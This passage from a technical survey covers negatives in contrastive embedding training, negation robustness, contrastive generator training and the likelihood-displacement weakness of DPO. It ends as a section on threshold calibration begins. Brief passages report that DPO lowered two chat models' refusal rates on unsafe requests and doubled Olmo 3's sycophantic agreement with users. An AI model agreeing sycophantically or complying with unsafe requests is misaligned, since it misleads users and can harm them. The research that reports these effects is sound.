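Negatives taken from other items in the batch take the least effort to obtain, but *Advancing Vietnamese Information Retrieval with Learning Objective and Benchmark* (2025) points out that a random negative may be too obvious or not really negative.

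How often the second problem occurs depends on the data. In *RzenEmbed*, Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that embeds text, images and video. They usually fill each batch from a single dataset, because its items resemble each other and make harder negatives. But one of their datasets sorts memes into only two categories. If both are equally common, about half the "negatives" in a batch have the correct label. With 20 equally common categories, about 5% would. Jian and colleagues therefore merged their image classification datasets into one.

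A second model can find harder negatives. It ranks a whole collection of passages by similarity to each question, and the trainer takes the top-ranked passages that nobody has labelled as correct. *NV-Embed* (2024) describes using an existing embedding model, E5-Mistral, for this. The trainer has to run the second model over the collection once before training. A bigger drawback is that the top-ranked unlabelled passages are also the most likely to be correct answers, so the trainer may use some correct answers as negatives.

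Mined negatives also become easier as the model learns. Li and colleagues replace a negative once its current similarity to the question is below 0.7 and 1.2 times that similarity is below its starting similarity. A negative that starts at 0.80 is replaced if it falls to 0.66, because 1.2 × 0.66 is 0.79, but not if it falls only to 0.68. The check needs almost no extra computation, because the loss already uses these similarities, but training still requires a pool of mined replacements. Adding this method to their other two improvements raised the average score on the English MTEB benchmark from 72.14 to 73.52, and on the Chinese one from 71.79 to 74.24. However, a valid answer in the pool may stay similar to the question because it is correct, and the rule then never removes it.

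Language models can write negative examples. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to write negated versions of 50,000 sentences. This method gives the trainer control over how the wrong text differs from the right one, but it requires running the language model on every sentence and filtering the output. Only 31,000 of the original sentences passed the filter. In one bad case, the original sentence said that the Red Cross had reported 400 deaths and that Mexican officials disputed this. GPT-3.5 wrote that 400 were not dead, which does not contradict the original. The filter rejects rewrites that differ from the original by too many characters. It does not check meaning, so a rewrite that changes only a few characters could still pass without contradicting the original.

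(Lee and colleagues' negatives, made by perturbing hidden representations, need no written text at all.)

### Why mislabelled negatives do so much damage

A mislabelled negative, which most papers call a false negative, is a valid text treated as wrong in the training data. InfoNCE pushes each negative away in proportion to its softmax share, which is large for a valid paraphrase because the paraphrase is close to the question.

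Suppose the labelled answer to a question has a similarity of 0.80 to the question, an unlabelled correct answer has 0.82, and a wrong passage has 0.70. If both unlabelled texts are used as negatives at a temperature of 0.05, the correct one gets a softmax share of 0.57 and the wrong one gets 0.05. About 92% of the total push away from the question then falls on a correct answer. A better encoder makes this worse because it places that answer even closer to the question.

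Some training methods add to the problem. Jian and colleagues multiply each negative's term in the loss by exp(α × similarity) to emphasise hard negatives. Since

exp(s/τ) × exp(αs) = exp(s(1/τ + α)),

this has the same effect on the shares as a lower temperature for the negatives alone, so it increases the damage when the closest negatives are valid.

This will probably raise a detector's false positive rate, because training has moved some valid outputs away from the texts they should match.

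Mislabelled negatives are common in popular training data. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined seven search datasets with about 680,000 training examples, each containing a question, its labelled passages and a list of hard negatives. They used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap language model, to look for negatives that answered the question, then passed the suspicious examples to the stronger GPT-4o. In MS MARCO, by far the largest dataset, GPT-4o found at least one mislabelled negative in 326,301 of 485,823 examples (67%, although the paper's text gives 56%). In SciDocsRR, a dataset of scientific papers, the share was about 3%. MS MARCO has so many mislabelled negatives because its annotators saw only a few passages per question, and people training models treat all the others as wrong.

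These counts are uncertain. On 670 pairs that people also labelled, GPT-4o's labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.39 with the human labels, and GPT-4o-mini's had 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is a similarity cut-off set relative to the positive. Moreira, Ak and colleagues (2026) use one in *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* for models that search document pages as images. They keep a mined negative only if its similarity to the question is below 95% of the positive's. If the positive scores 0.80, the limit is 0.76, so they would drop a candidate at 0.78 and keep one at 0.70.

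This takes almost no extra computation, since the mining model has already computed the scores. But it relies on valid passages scoring nearly as high as the labelled one. A correct answer in unusual wording may score 0.70 and stay among the negatives. The right percentage also depends on the mining model. Some models give even unrelated texts similarities above 0.6, so 5% covers a larger share of the range their scores span.

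Jian and colleagues compare each negative with the positive text rather than with the question. If the similarity exceeds a fixed threshold, they leave that negative out of the loss for that question. The filter also works on negatives from the rest of the batch, where it catches near-duplicates of the right answer. It can fail to remove a correct answer that has little else in common with the labelled one. Their model had the best overall score on MMEB, a benchmark for embeddings of text and images, but the filter was one of several parts of their method.

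The third remedy is to have a language model read the passages and correct the labels. Thakur and colleagues used GPT-4o to find mislabelled negatives and tried three ways of handling them: discarding the whole training example, dropping only the mislabelled negatives, and relabelling them as positives.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, use an open model, Qwen3-32B, in two steps:

1. The model copies out the part of each passage that answers the question, or reports that there is none.
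2. It ranks these extracts by how well they answer the question.

Negatives that rank above the labelled passage become positives. Those that rank below it but contain some answer are discarded, and those with no answer remain negatives.

The table shows scores for the same small encoder, E5-base, on 16 search datasets from the BEIR benchmark. Each score measures the quality of the first ten search results on a scale from 0 to 1. The second column covers the seven datasets with kinds of data that the encoder had not seen in training.

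| Treatment of suspected mislabelled negatives | All 16 | 7 unseen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.425 |
| 95% cut-off | 0.511 | 0.431 |
| Discard the whole example (GPT-4o) | 0.506 | 0.423 |
| Drop the negative (GPT-4o) | 0.511 | 0.431 |
| Relabel as positive (GPT-4o) | 0.515 | 0.445 |
| Relabel some, drop others (Qwen3-32B) | 0.521 | 0.446 |

Discarding whole examples removed about half the training data and made the encoder slightly worse. Dropping negatives gave a small gain, and the 95% cut-off did just as well at far lower cost. Relabelling gave a larger gain, mostly on unseen kinds of data, perhaps because it also gives the encoder new correct answers to learn from. On a much larger encoder, Qwen2.5-7B, Thakur and colleagues found that only relabelling helped. The encoder scored 0.504 without changes, 0.502 after dropping negatives and 0.518 after relabelling.

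The lead of the last row is less certain. Choi and colleagues' figures for no treatment and for GPT-4o relabelling are identical to those Thakur and colleagues had published, so the comparison is between two groups' training runs. Choi and colleagues also report a score for relabelling alone with E5-base, but on all 16 datasets it matches Thakur and colleagues' results for dropping negatives with the cheaper model, which looks like a copying error. Their results on a larger encoder based on Mistral-7B are better evidence that the two steps work well together. The score there was 0.546 without changes, 0.547 with dropping alone, 0.551 with relabelling alone and 0.554 with both.

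Relabelling also needs a good labelling model. When Choi and colleagues used the smaller Qwen3-8B, the E5 score fell to 0.501, below the score with no treatment. On average, the smaller model relabelled 3.1 of the ten negatives per question and dropped 3.9, compared with 1.6 and 2.2 for the 32-billion-parameter model. It probably misjudged some negatives as containing answers.

GPT-4o can also mistake a wrong passage for a relevant one. When a question in Thakur and colleagues' data asked which of two magazines, Latin Mass Magazine or Saveur, is about food, GPT-4o accepted a passage about a third magazine, Food & Wine. This does little harm in a search engine, but relabelling a wrong answer as a positive trains a detector's encoder to place it among the valid ones, which makes the error harder to catch. Someone training a detector mainly to catch errors should therefore drop doubtful negatives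 and relabel only the clear cases.

The cost is considerable. GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper model, flagged about two thirds of the examples, so checking with it first saved only about a third of the calls to GPT-4o.

### Negation as a test case

Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes its wording but reverses its meaning, so it is a good test of what an encoder has learned from the pairs.

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) made such tests automatically in *Sentence Smith*. Their software turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph and writes a new sentence from it. For example, it changes "The snake bites the tiger" to "The tiger bites the snake". They kept a new sentence only if a separate model gave a probability above 90% that it contradicted the original. Two people who checked 200 of the pairs agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them.

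They then compared each original with its edited version and with a true paraphrase. An edit fools an embedding model if the edited sentence is at least as close to the original as the paraphrase is. These are the averages over 29 models:

| Edit | Share of cases that fool the model |
|---|---|
| Replacing a word with its opposite | 30.96% |
| Adding or removing a negation | 29.17% |
| Swapping who does what | 20.84% |
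| Removing a detail | 10.33% |
| Replacing a word with a broader term | 8.69% |

How often an embedding model places a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase depends heavily on how similar the paraphrase is. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested ten embedding models on sentence pairs from STS-B. The models placed the first sentence closer to its negation in about 23% of cases when people had rated the pair as nearly equivalent, and in 52% when they had rated it as roughly equivalent.

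The similarity cut-offs can also remove negatives that should be kept, as one of Cao's examples shows. The model gte-base gives the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.82 to a paraphrase and 0.94 to its negation. With the paraphrase as the positive, a 95% cut-off sets the limit at 0.78. A filter meant to remove valid texts would therefore discard the negation, which is the most useful negative for training the encoder. Trainers who add negated sentences on purpose should exempt them from such filters.

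Truong and colleagues built their training set around these sentences. Each example contains an original sentence, a hedged version as the positive and a negated version as the negative. For "I will go to school", the positive might be "I will probably go to school" and the negative "I will not go to school". Both share most of their words with the original, so word overlap does little to distinguish them.

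For variety, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for four kinds of negation: negating the verb, using words like "no" or "never", adding a prefix or suffix such as "un-" or "-less", and using a word with the opposite meaning. GPT-3.5 kept repeating the same few hedges, so each prompt included a hedge chosen at random from a list of 179. With four negations and two hedges for each of the 31,000 sentences, they had 248,000 examples.

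They used these to fine-tune MPNet, a widely used sentence encoder:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR (search with negation) | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR (search with exclusions) | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Ordinary search | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Clustering by topic | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| Sentence similarity | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| Classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Average of 56 general datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

NevIR contains pairs of documents that differ in a negation, with a matching question for each document. A model gets a pair right only if it ranks the documents correctly for both questions, so random guessing scores 25%. The original MPNet scored below 25%, probably because it often ranked the same document first for both questions. After fine-tuning, it scored well above chance but still failed on most pairs.

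The general average fell by less than two points, but the score on ordinary search fell by more than seven. Search depends on matching topics, and this training pushes apart sentences on the same topic. Adding the hedged sentences reduced this loss somewhat. On a smaller set of search tests, MPNet scored 48.5 originally, 30.9 after training on negation data alone and 34.6 after training on both kinds. Negation data alone gave a slightly better average on the four negation tests, 55.6 against 54.2.

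Cao proposes leaving the encoder unchanged and giving more weight to the dimensions that respond to negation. For each dimension k, the method computes how much more that dimension adds to a sentence's similarity with a paraphrase than to its similarity with a negation. With v_k as the rescaled average of this difference over many examples, the weight is

w_k = exp(a v_k) / Σ_i exp(a v_i)

and the constant a sets how strongly the weights favour negation. Cao reports significant improvements on both simple and complex negation tests. Other tasks keep using the original vectors, so their results do not suffer. But reweighting can only amplify differences that the embedding already contains.

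When accuracy matters more than speed, a language model can read the texts together instead of comparing stored vectors. Truong and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 74% on NevIR without special training.

### Auditing a set of pairs

Most of these problems can be found before training:

- Write down what counts as valid for the task, then check a random sample of positives and negatives against it.
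- Have people label a few hundred of the hardest negatives without seeing any model's verdict. If 20 out of 200 turn out to be valid, the true share is probably between 6% and 15%.
- Check the positives too. Thakur and colleagues found a question about the founding year of the top ice hockey league whose labelled passage gave 1997, while a "negative" gave the correct year, 1917. Choi and colleagues note that the answer may also lie beyond the point where the encoder cuts off a long passage.
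- Compare how many words the positives and the negatives share with their anchors. If the positives share far more, the encoder can reduce the loss by matching words. Gao and colleagues suggest that entailments work well partly because their word overlap is low (39%, against 60% for pairs of similar questions from Quora).
- If a batch comes from a dataset with C equally common categories, expect about 1/C of its negatives to be mislabelled.
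- Count how many of the deliberately written negatives a similarity filter would remove.
- Compare the labelling model with human labels before letting it change the data.
- If there are several datasets, train a small encoder without each one in turn. Thakur and colleagues raised the average score on 14 BEIR datasets from 0.519 to 0.525 by removing ELI5, a collection of questions with long explanatory answers. Keeping only seven of their 15 datasets raised it to 0.529 with 42.5% of the data.

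## Training a text generator to prefer correct outputs over incorrect ones

An encoder trained on well-chosen pairs can rank finished texts without changing how the generator writes them, but the same kind of contrast can also train the generator itself. In an early method, CLAPS, Lee and colleagues made examples with adversarial perturbations and trained the generator on them with a contrastive loss.

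### CLAPS: near misses and distant matches

CLAPS is for models with an encoder that reads the source text and a decoder that writes the output. Ordinary next-token training continues alongside it. For each source and its correct output, Lee and colleagues add four steps:

1. They compute sentence embeddings for the source and for the correct output.
2. They make a wrong example, the imposter, with a single adversarial step. With H for the decoder's hidden representations and g for the gradient of the correct output's log-likelihood, the imposter is H − ε g/‖g‖.
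3. They make an extra right example, the distant target. A step of length η makes the output's vector less similar to the source's. This also disturbs the words that the decoder would write, so another step of length η moves the representations back towards the original output distribution.
4. They apply InfoNCE twice, once with the correct output as the positive and once with the distant target. The negatives are the imposter and the other outputs in the batch.

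Lee and colleagues describe the imposter's step (ε) as small and the distant target's (η) as large, but the two were equal for translation (3.0) and summarisation (1.0). They differed only for question generation, where ε was 1.0 and η was 3.0. The two kinds of example therefore differ mostly in the direction of their steps.

Imposters might help by making the correct output harder to distinguish from incorrect ones. Suppose the correct output has a similarity of 0.8 to the source and 15 other outputs in the batch have 0.1. At temperature 0.1, the correct output's share is 0.987 and the loss is only 0.014, so the model has almost nothing to learn. Adding an imposter at 0.75 cuts the share to 0.617 and raises the loss to 0.48. A distant target at 0.6, competing with the imposter and the same 15 outputs, has a loss of 1.72.

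Lee and colleagues fine-tuned T5-small, a 60-million-parameter model, on translating Romanian into English, summarising BBC news articles and writing questions about a paragraph. They used a batch size of 128 and a temperature of 0.1. ROUGE-L, like BLEU, measures overlap with a reference text.

| Training | Translation (BLEU) | Summarisation (ROUGE-L) | Questions (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction only | 32.43 | 29.16 | 21.00 |
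| With in-batch negatives | 32.03 | 29.41 | 20.91 |
| With imposters | 32.55 | 30.74 | 21.25 |
| With distant targets | 33.50 | 30.42 | 21.38 |
| With both (CLAPS) | 33.96 | 30.59 | 21.55 |

Plain in-batch contrast lowered both BLEU scores. This was a weak test of the method, though, because the batch was split across several processors, so each example was compared with only 16 or 32 outputs.

For translation, most of the gain came from the distant targets. Imposters alone added 0.12 points, less than the 0.56 that another method gained by adding random noise to the source's word embeddings. Imposters helped more with summarisation, where training with them alone gave a slightly higher ROUGE-L score than training with both imposters and distant targets.

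In a small blind study, 20 judges compared outputs from CLAPS with outputs from the ordinary model, using 20 summaries and 20 questions. CLAPS won the votes of 70% of the judges on summaries and 85% on questions. If each judge had one vote, 70% is 14 out of 20, and judges choosing at random would favor CLAPS at least that strongly about 6% of the time. They would match the result for questions much less often.

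The test inputs were ordinary, so the gains show better generalisation, not resistance to attack. The perturbed representations also don't have to correspond to any sentence. When Lee and colleagues picked the most likely token at each position, the distant target for "Hillary's struggle was more attractive" came out as "Hilary's fight was more attractive", a fair paraphrase, but the imposter came out as "Thearies' battle fight has attractive appealing". Generators' real mistakes are usually fluent, so learning to reject incoherent text is poor practice for catching them.

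Some CLAPS summaries are fluent but factually wrong. One article reported a high risk of avalanches in the Peak District, but the summary said a large avalanche had hit parts of England. Another article quoted Joe Biden saying "Vive le Canada" to the Canadian leader, but the summary gave the phrase as the prime minister's name. An unfaithful summary can still share many words with the reference, so a higher ROUGE score is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

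### CoNT: learning from the generator's own outputs

The generator's own outputs are the obvious source of realistic mistakes. *CoNT* (An, Feng and colleagues, 2022) first trains the generator normally, then has it produce several candidate outputs for each source and contrasts these with the reference and with each other. The negatives become harder as the generator improves, because it keeps producing new candidates. This also exposes the generator to some of its own errors, which teacher forcing does not do.

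Some of these candidates are nearly right, so treating them all as equally wrong would be a mistake. An and colleagues rank them by their overlap with the reference and use a margin loss on each pair:

L = max(0, cos(source, worse) − cos(source, better) + γ × difference in rank)

With γ = 0.01, the best candidate has to beat the second by 0.01 in cosine similarity and the tenth by 0.09. Mislabelled negatives are less of a problem here, since a good candidate ranks near the top and faces only small margins against its neighbours. (A correct candidate in unusual wording will still rank too low, because overlap decides the order.)

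CLAPS uses its sentence embeddings only during training. CoNT also uses its embeddings to choose the final output. It scores each candidate by adding α times the candidate's similarity to the source and (1 − α) times its likelihood. For example, at α = 0.5, a candidate with likelihood 0.30 and similarity 0.60 scores 0.45, while one with likelihood 0.25 and similarity 0.70 scores 0.475, so CoNT chooses the less likely candidate.

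On the Romanian translation task, T5-small scored 28.21 BLEU with ordinary training. An and colleagues changed the loss and the negatives separately, with these results:

| | In-batch negatives | With the generator's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 27.79 | 29.64 |
| Ranked margin loss | 29.86 | 30.91 |

The ranked loss contributed about as much as the better negatives. When similarity was not used to choose the output, the best score was 30.54. Using similarity mattered more on a German translation task, where it raised BLEU from 34.69 to 35.55.

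These figures are not comparable with the 33.96 for CLAPS. An and colleagues list CLAPS at 29.41, which in Lee and colleagues' results is its score on a different measure, BLEU-4. Summarisation allows a more direct comparison because both methods were tested on the same articles. CoNT scored 31.86 on ROUGE-L and CLAPS scored 30.59. The gain was much smaller on a strong model. PEGASUS-large, a summariser with 560 million parameters, went from 39.25 to 39.46. Training also took two to four times as long as usual.

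In An and colleagues' plots of the representations, in-batch contrast separated a source's candidates from unrelated texts, which the ordinary model could mostly do already, but did not separate good candidates from bad ones. Similarities trained with InfoNCE also did not help in choosing an output. With the generator's own outputs and the ranked loss, many of the bad candidates moved away from the reference. These results are relevant to detection, but "good" meant overlap with a reference throughout, and no reference is available when the model is in use.

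### SimCTG: spreading out tokens to reduce repetition

Contrastive training can also target faults unrelated to truth, such as repetition. Generators that always pick the most likely continuation tend to repeat themselves. In *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, Su, Lan and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the model representing different tokens too similarly. In GPT-2, the hidden representations of different tokens in a sentence had cosine similarities above 0.95.

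For each token, the SimCTG training method treats every other token in the same text as a negative, so it involves no incorrect text. For two tokens with similarity s, the loss is max(0, ρ − 1 + s), where ρ is the margin. At the preferred margin of 0.5, a pair with similarity 0.95 has a loss of 0.45, and a pair with similarity below 0.5 has none.

They pair this with a decoding rule called contrastive search. It takes the few likeliest next tokens and chooses the one with the highest value of

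(1 − α) × probability − α × (highest similarity to any earlier token)

With α = 0.6, a token with probability 0.5 and similarity 0.9 scores −0.34, while a token with probability 0.2 and similarity 0.4 scores −0.16, so the generator chooses the second token.

Su and colleagues measured diversity on continuations of Wikipedia articles, where 1 means no repeated runs of two to four words:

| | Likeliest token each time | Contrastive search |
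|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 with SimCTG | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Human text scored 0.95. Training alone hardly changed the output, so the decoding rule is essential. Random sampling from an ordinary GPT-2 also reached 0.94, but human raters found that text less coherent, rating it 2.92 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for SimCTG with contrastive search.

Contrastive training may not be essential for contrastive search. Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, applied the search without this training to existing models in 16 languages and found that it clearly beat earlier decoding methods. In 12 of the languages, human raters rated the output close to human text.

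Coherent, varied text can still be false. In one output that Su and colleagues showcase, the film critic Roger Ebert says that Tetris was better than "the original game".

### Preference optimisation as a contrast

CLAPS and CoNT contrast vectors to improve the text indirectly. The method commonly used today contrasts the probabilities the generator gives two answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a model to score answers and then trains the generator to score well.

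Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. It also needs a reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the generator from before this stage. The loss comes from the older method's goal, which is to earn a high reward r without moving far from the reference model. The ideal generator for that goal is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

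where β sets the penalty for moving away and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x), since it sums over every possible answer. But solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

and the last term is the same for both answers to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues assume that people prefer y⁺ with probability σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Z(x) then cancels, and the loss for the generator π_θ is

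L = −log σ( β [ log( π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) shows that this loss is InfoNCE with a single negative, where each answer's score is β times its log-ratio instead of a similarity divided by a temperature. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) reaches the same result from statistics, treating the rejected answer as one random sample for estimating a sum too large to compute.

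The gradient raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, weighted by β σ(r⁻ − r⁺), where r is now the reward implied by the generator. Pairs that the generator still ranks wrongly therefore get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the generator could degenerate without this weighting.

Because Z(x) cancels, the implied reward is limited as a detector. It can rank two answers to the same prompt, but the unknown term differs from prompt to prompt, so training does not set one cut-off for all prompts. The contrastive losses for encoders have the same limitation.

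### When both answers become less likely

DPO has another weakness that follows from using only a difference. At the start the generator equals the reference model, both log-ratios are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training changes the log-probability of the preferred answer by −2 and that of the rejected answer by −9. Then

β × (−2 − (−9)) = 0.7

σ(0.7) ≈ 0.67

L = −log 0.67 ≈ 0.40

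The loss is much lower, but the preferred answer now has only e^−2, or about 14%, of its original probability. Log-probability changes of +2 for the preferred answer and −5 for the rejected one would have given the same loss.

This happens in practice. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on conversations with preference labels. The log-probability of preferred answers fell by 11.90 on average and that of rejected answers by 26.35. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-2 Medium went over the same 100 pairs a thousand times:

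| Pass | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

A thousand passes is far more than anyone would use on a real model, but the preferred answers had already lost 33 units by the hundredth pass. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both kinds of answer also lose likelihood on test data.

Training a model to prefer one answer over another can make the preferred answer less likely, which makes other answers more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign when the answers that become more likely are just as good, and catastrophic when they are worse. In one of their simplest experiments, which used a single prompt and one-word answers, they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never".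 The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

DPO training intended to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests instead lowered their refusal rates, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Each model had written two answers per request, and a judge preferred refusals to compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so they were similar in meaning, like "No" and "Never".

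### Why similar answers cause the trouble

Training a generator to prefer "No" over "Never" can promote "Yes", as an invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows. The generator scores each possible next word by the dot product of its hidden representation with a vector for that word. The first coordinate stands for agreement, with Yes = (1, 1), No = (−1, 1) and Never = (−2, 1). To favour "No" over "Never", the gradient moves the hidden representation along the difference of their vectors, which is (1, 0). Because "Never" is the stronger denial, this direction points towards agreement, and the score of "Yes" rises.

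A step of length 1 changes the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by 1, −1 and −2. If their probabilities were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, they become 0.51, 0.41 and 0.08. The loss is lower because "No" is now more than five times as likely as "Never", up from twice, but "Yes" has become the most likely answer.

For whole answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES. With h⁺ and h⁻ for the sums of the hidden representations over the preferred and the rejected answer, it is

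CHES = h⁺ · h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖²

They sorted two preference datasets by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The probability of the preferred answers rose in groups with low scores and fell in groups with high scores, with larger falls at higher scores. The number of word edits between the two answers did not predict the fall, so a trainer cannot find the pairs that cause it just by comparing the texts.

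Encoders learn most from hard negatives, wrong texts that are close to the right one. The usual advice to train on them may not carry over to generators trained with DPO, because pairs of right and wrong answers that the model represents similarly are the most likely to make the right answer less probable.

DPO can also lower the probability of both answers for a more general reason. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different goal, which penalises movement away from the reference model only on the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset is at least as good as those in it, every optimum of that goal cuts both answers to at most 1/e (about 37%) of their original probability. This condition is very likely to hold with only two answers per prompt, and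 the DPO loss by itself does not discourage such solutions.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, in a single training step, an answer gains probability if it wins more of its comparisons than the generator's implied rewards predict. An answer that wins 60% of the time when the generator predicts 80% loses probability, even though it is usually preferred.

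*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why DPO improves models despite all this. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-probability of most tokens changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in an answer typically lost about 10. If a 200-token answer loses 12 units in total and one token accounts for 10, the others lose 0.01 each on average. The exact answer has become very unlikely, but the model may still write something close to it with one word changed. Whether that is harmless depends on the word, since a changed date or a missing "not" could make the answer wrong.

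### Remedies

Razin and colleagues address this by removing the similar pairs. When they kept only the 5% of pairs in the refusal data with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the problem returned when they kept more. Adding an ordinary next-token loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less. Filtering needs only one pass of the model over the data, but discarding at least 85% of a preference dataset is expensive if people wrote the labels.

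Other remedies keep the data and change the loss. Im and colleagues add a penalty when the combined probability of the two answers changes:

λ ( log [ (p⁺ + p⁻) / (p⁺_ref + p⁻_ref) ] )²

Each p is adjusted for length to give the typical probability per token. If the reference values are 0.5 and 0.4, moving to 0.55 and 0.35 incurs no penalty, because the total is still 0.9. Moving to 0.45 and 0.25 incurs a penalty of 0.063λ. The penalty lets the generator learn the preference but discourages it from making both answers less likely. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the change raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, by more than 20% in relative terms, and scores on general benchmarks by more than 9%.

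Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the push on rejected answers that are already very unlikely. They multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio by a gate,

gate = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

where s is the typical probability per token. At s = 0.2 the gate is 0.99 and DPO works as usual. At s = 0.05 it is 0.08, and the push nearly stops. They compared this with several earlier remedies on Pythia-410M and 5,000 pairs:

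| Method | Change in gap | Change in preferred answers | Change in unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| More fine-tuning before DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

DPO-Shift reduces the weight of all rejected answers on a schedule, IPO aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one, and Cal-DPO ties the implied rewards to fixed targets. The two methods with the widest gaps did the most damage elsewhere, so the gap alone is a bad measure of success. Cal-DPO does nearly as well as the gate, which suggests that what matters is having some limit on the push. These are changes in likelihood on a very small model, but judges comparing the written answers also tended to favour the gated versions, including on 7-billion-parameter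 models.

SquaredPO, by Pipano and colleagues, replaces the penalty that DPO is based on. Its loss divides the constant β by the answer's current probability ratio, so an answer that has lost probability counts for more. If the rejected answer's log-probability falls by 2 and the preferred answer's doesn't change, the DPO loss at β = 0.1 falls from 0.69 to 0.60, while the SquaredPO loss falls to 0.21, leaving much less to gain from lowering the rejected answer's probability further. They report less displacement than with DPO and competitive results on standard tests after training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts.

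Two methods from 2026 try to use the difficult pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) proposes MixDPO, which builds on training with pairs in order of difficulty but keeps the hard ones. On Llama-3-8B, it consistently beat two versions of DPO that add terms to support the preferred answer. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses difficult pairs only to compare small changes to the model. A change is favourable if it makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. This tests directly for the desired result, whereas DPO accepts any change that widens the gap between the two answers.

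No single remedy has become standard, and results on likelihood do not show which is best. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a generator's probability ratios can rank every pair correctly without the generator writing better answers. A trainer should log the likelihood of preferred answers and also check newly sampled answers against the standard that matters for the task.

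### Preference pairs in current models

DPO is still used regularly, mostly as one of several training stages. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a single pass of DPO with β = 0.1 to improve writing, instruction following and safety. Part of the safety data pairs a refusal with the model's own unsafe answer, which is the kind of clear contrast that Razin and colleagues recommend.

Many preference pairs now come from two models of different strength. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open family of models, the developers took preferred answers from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone made the model worse on every task they tested, probably because it had already learned from better data. Training it to prefer these answers over the weak model's still brought strong gains in mathematics and code.

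The recipe does not always work unchanged on other models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) used the same preference data on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The loss converged, but the model was less accurate after DPO than before. DPO helped only after the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly over those parts.

In pairs like these, the rejected output is the one written by a weaker model, and it may not be incorrect. The generator can learn any consistent difference between the two models' outputs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, going along with what a user says, more than doubled during the DPO stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed.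 Training only on the strong-versus-weak pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

Ideally, the two answers in a training pair would differ only in correctness, so that the model learns nothing else from them. But such answers are often very similar, which makes displacement more likely.

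## Testing whether embedding distance can detect wrong outputs

A generator trained to prefer correct answers will still write some wrong ones. It would take little compute to check for them by embedding each output and measuring its distance from a text it should match, such as its source document. Contrastive training only ranks the candidates for one question, so a detector still needs a cut-off that works across questions. Most of the tests below define a valid output as one that is faithful to its source, and a few use correctness instead.

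### Calibrating a threshold

The procedure has four steps:

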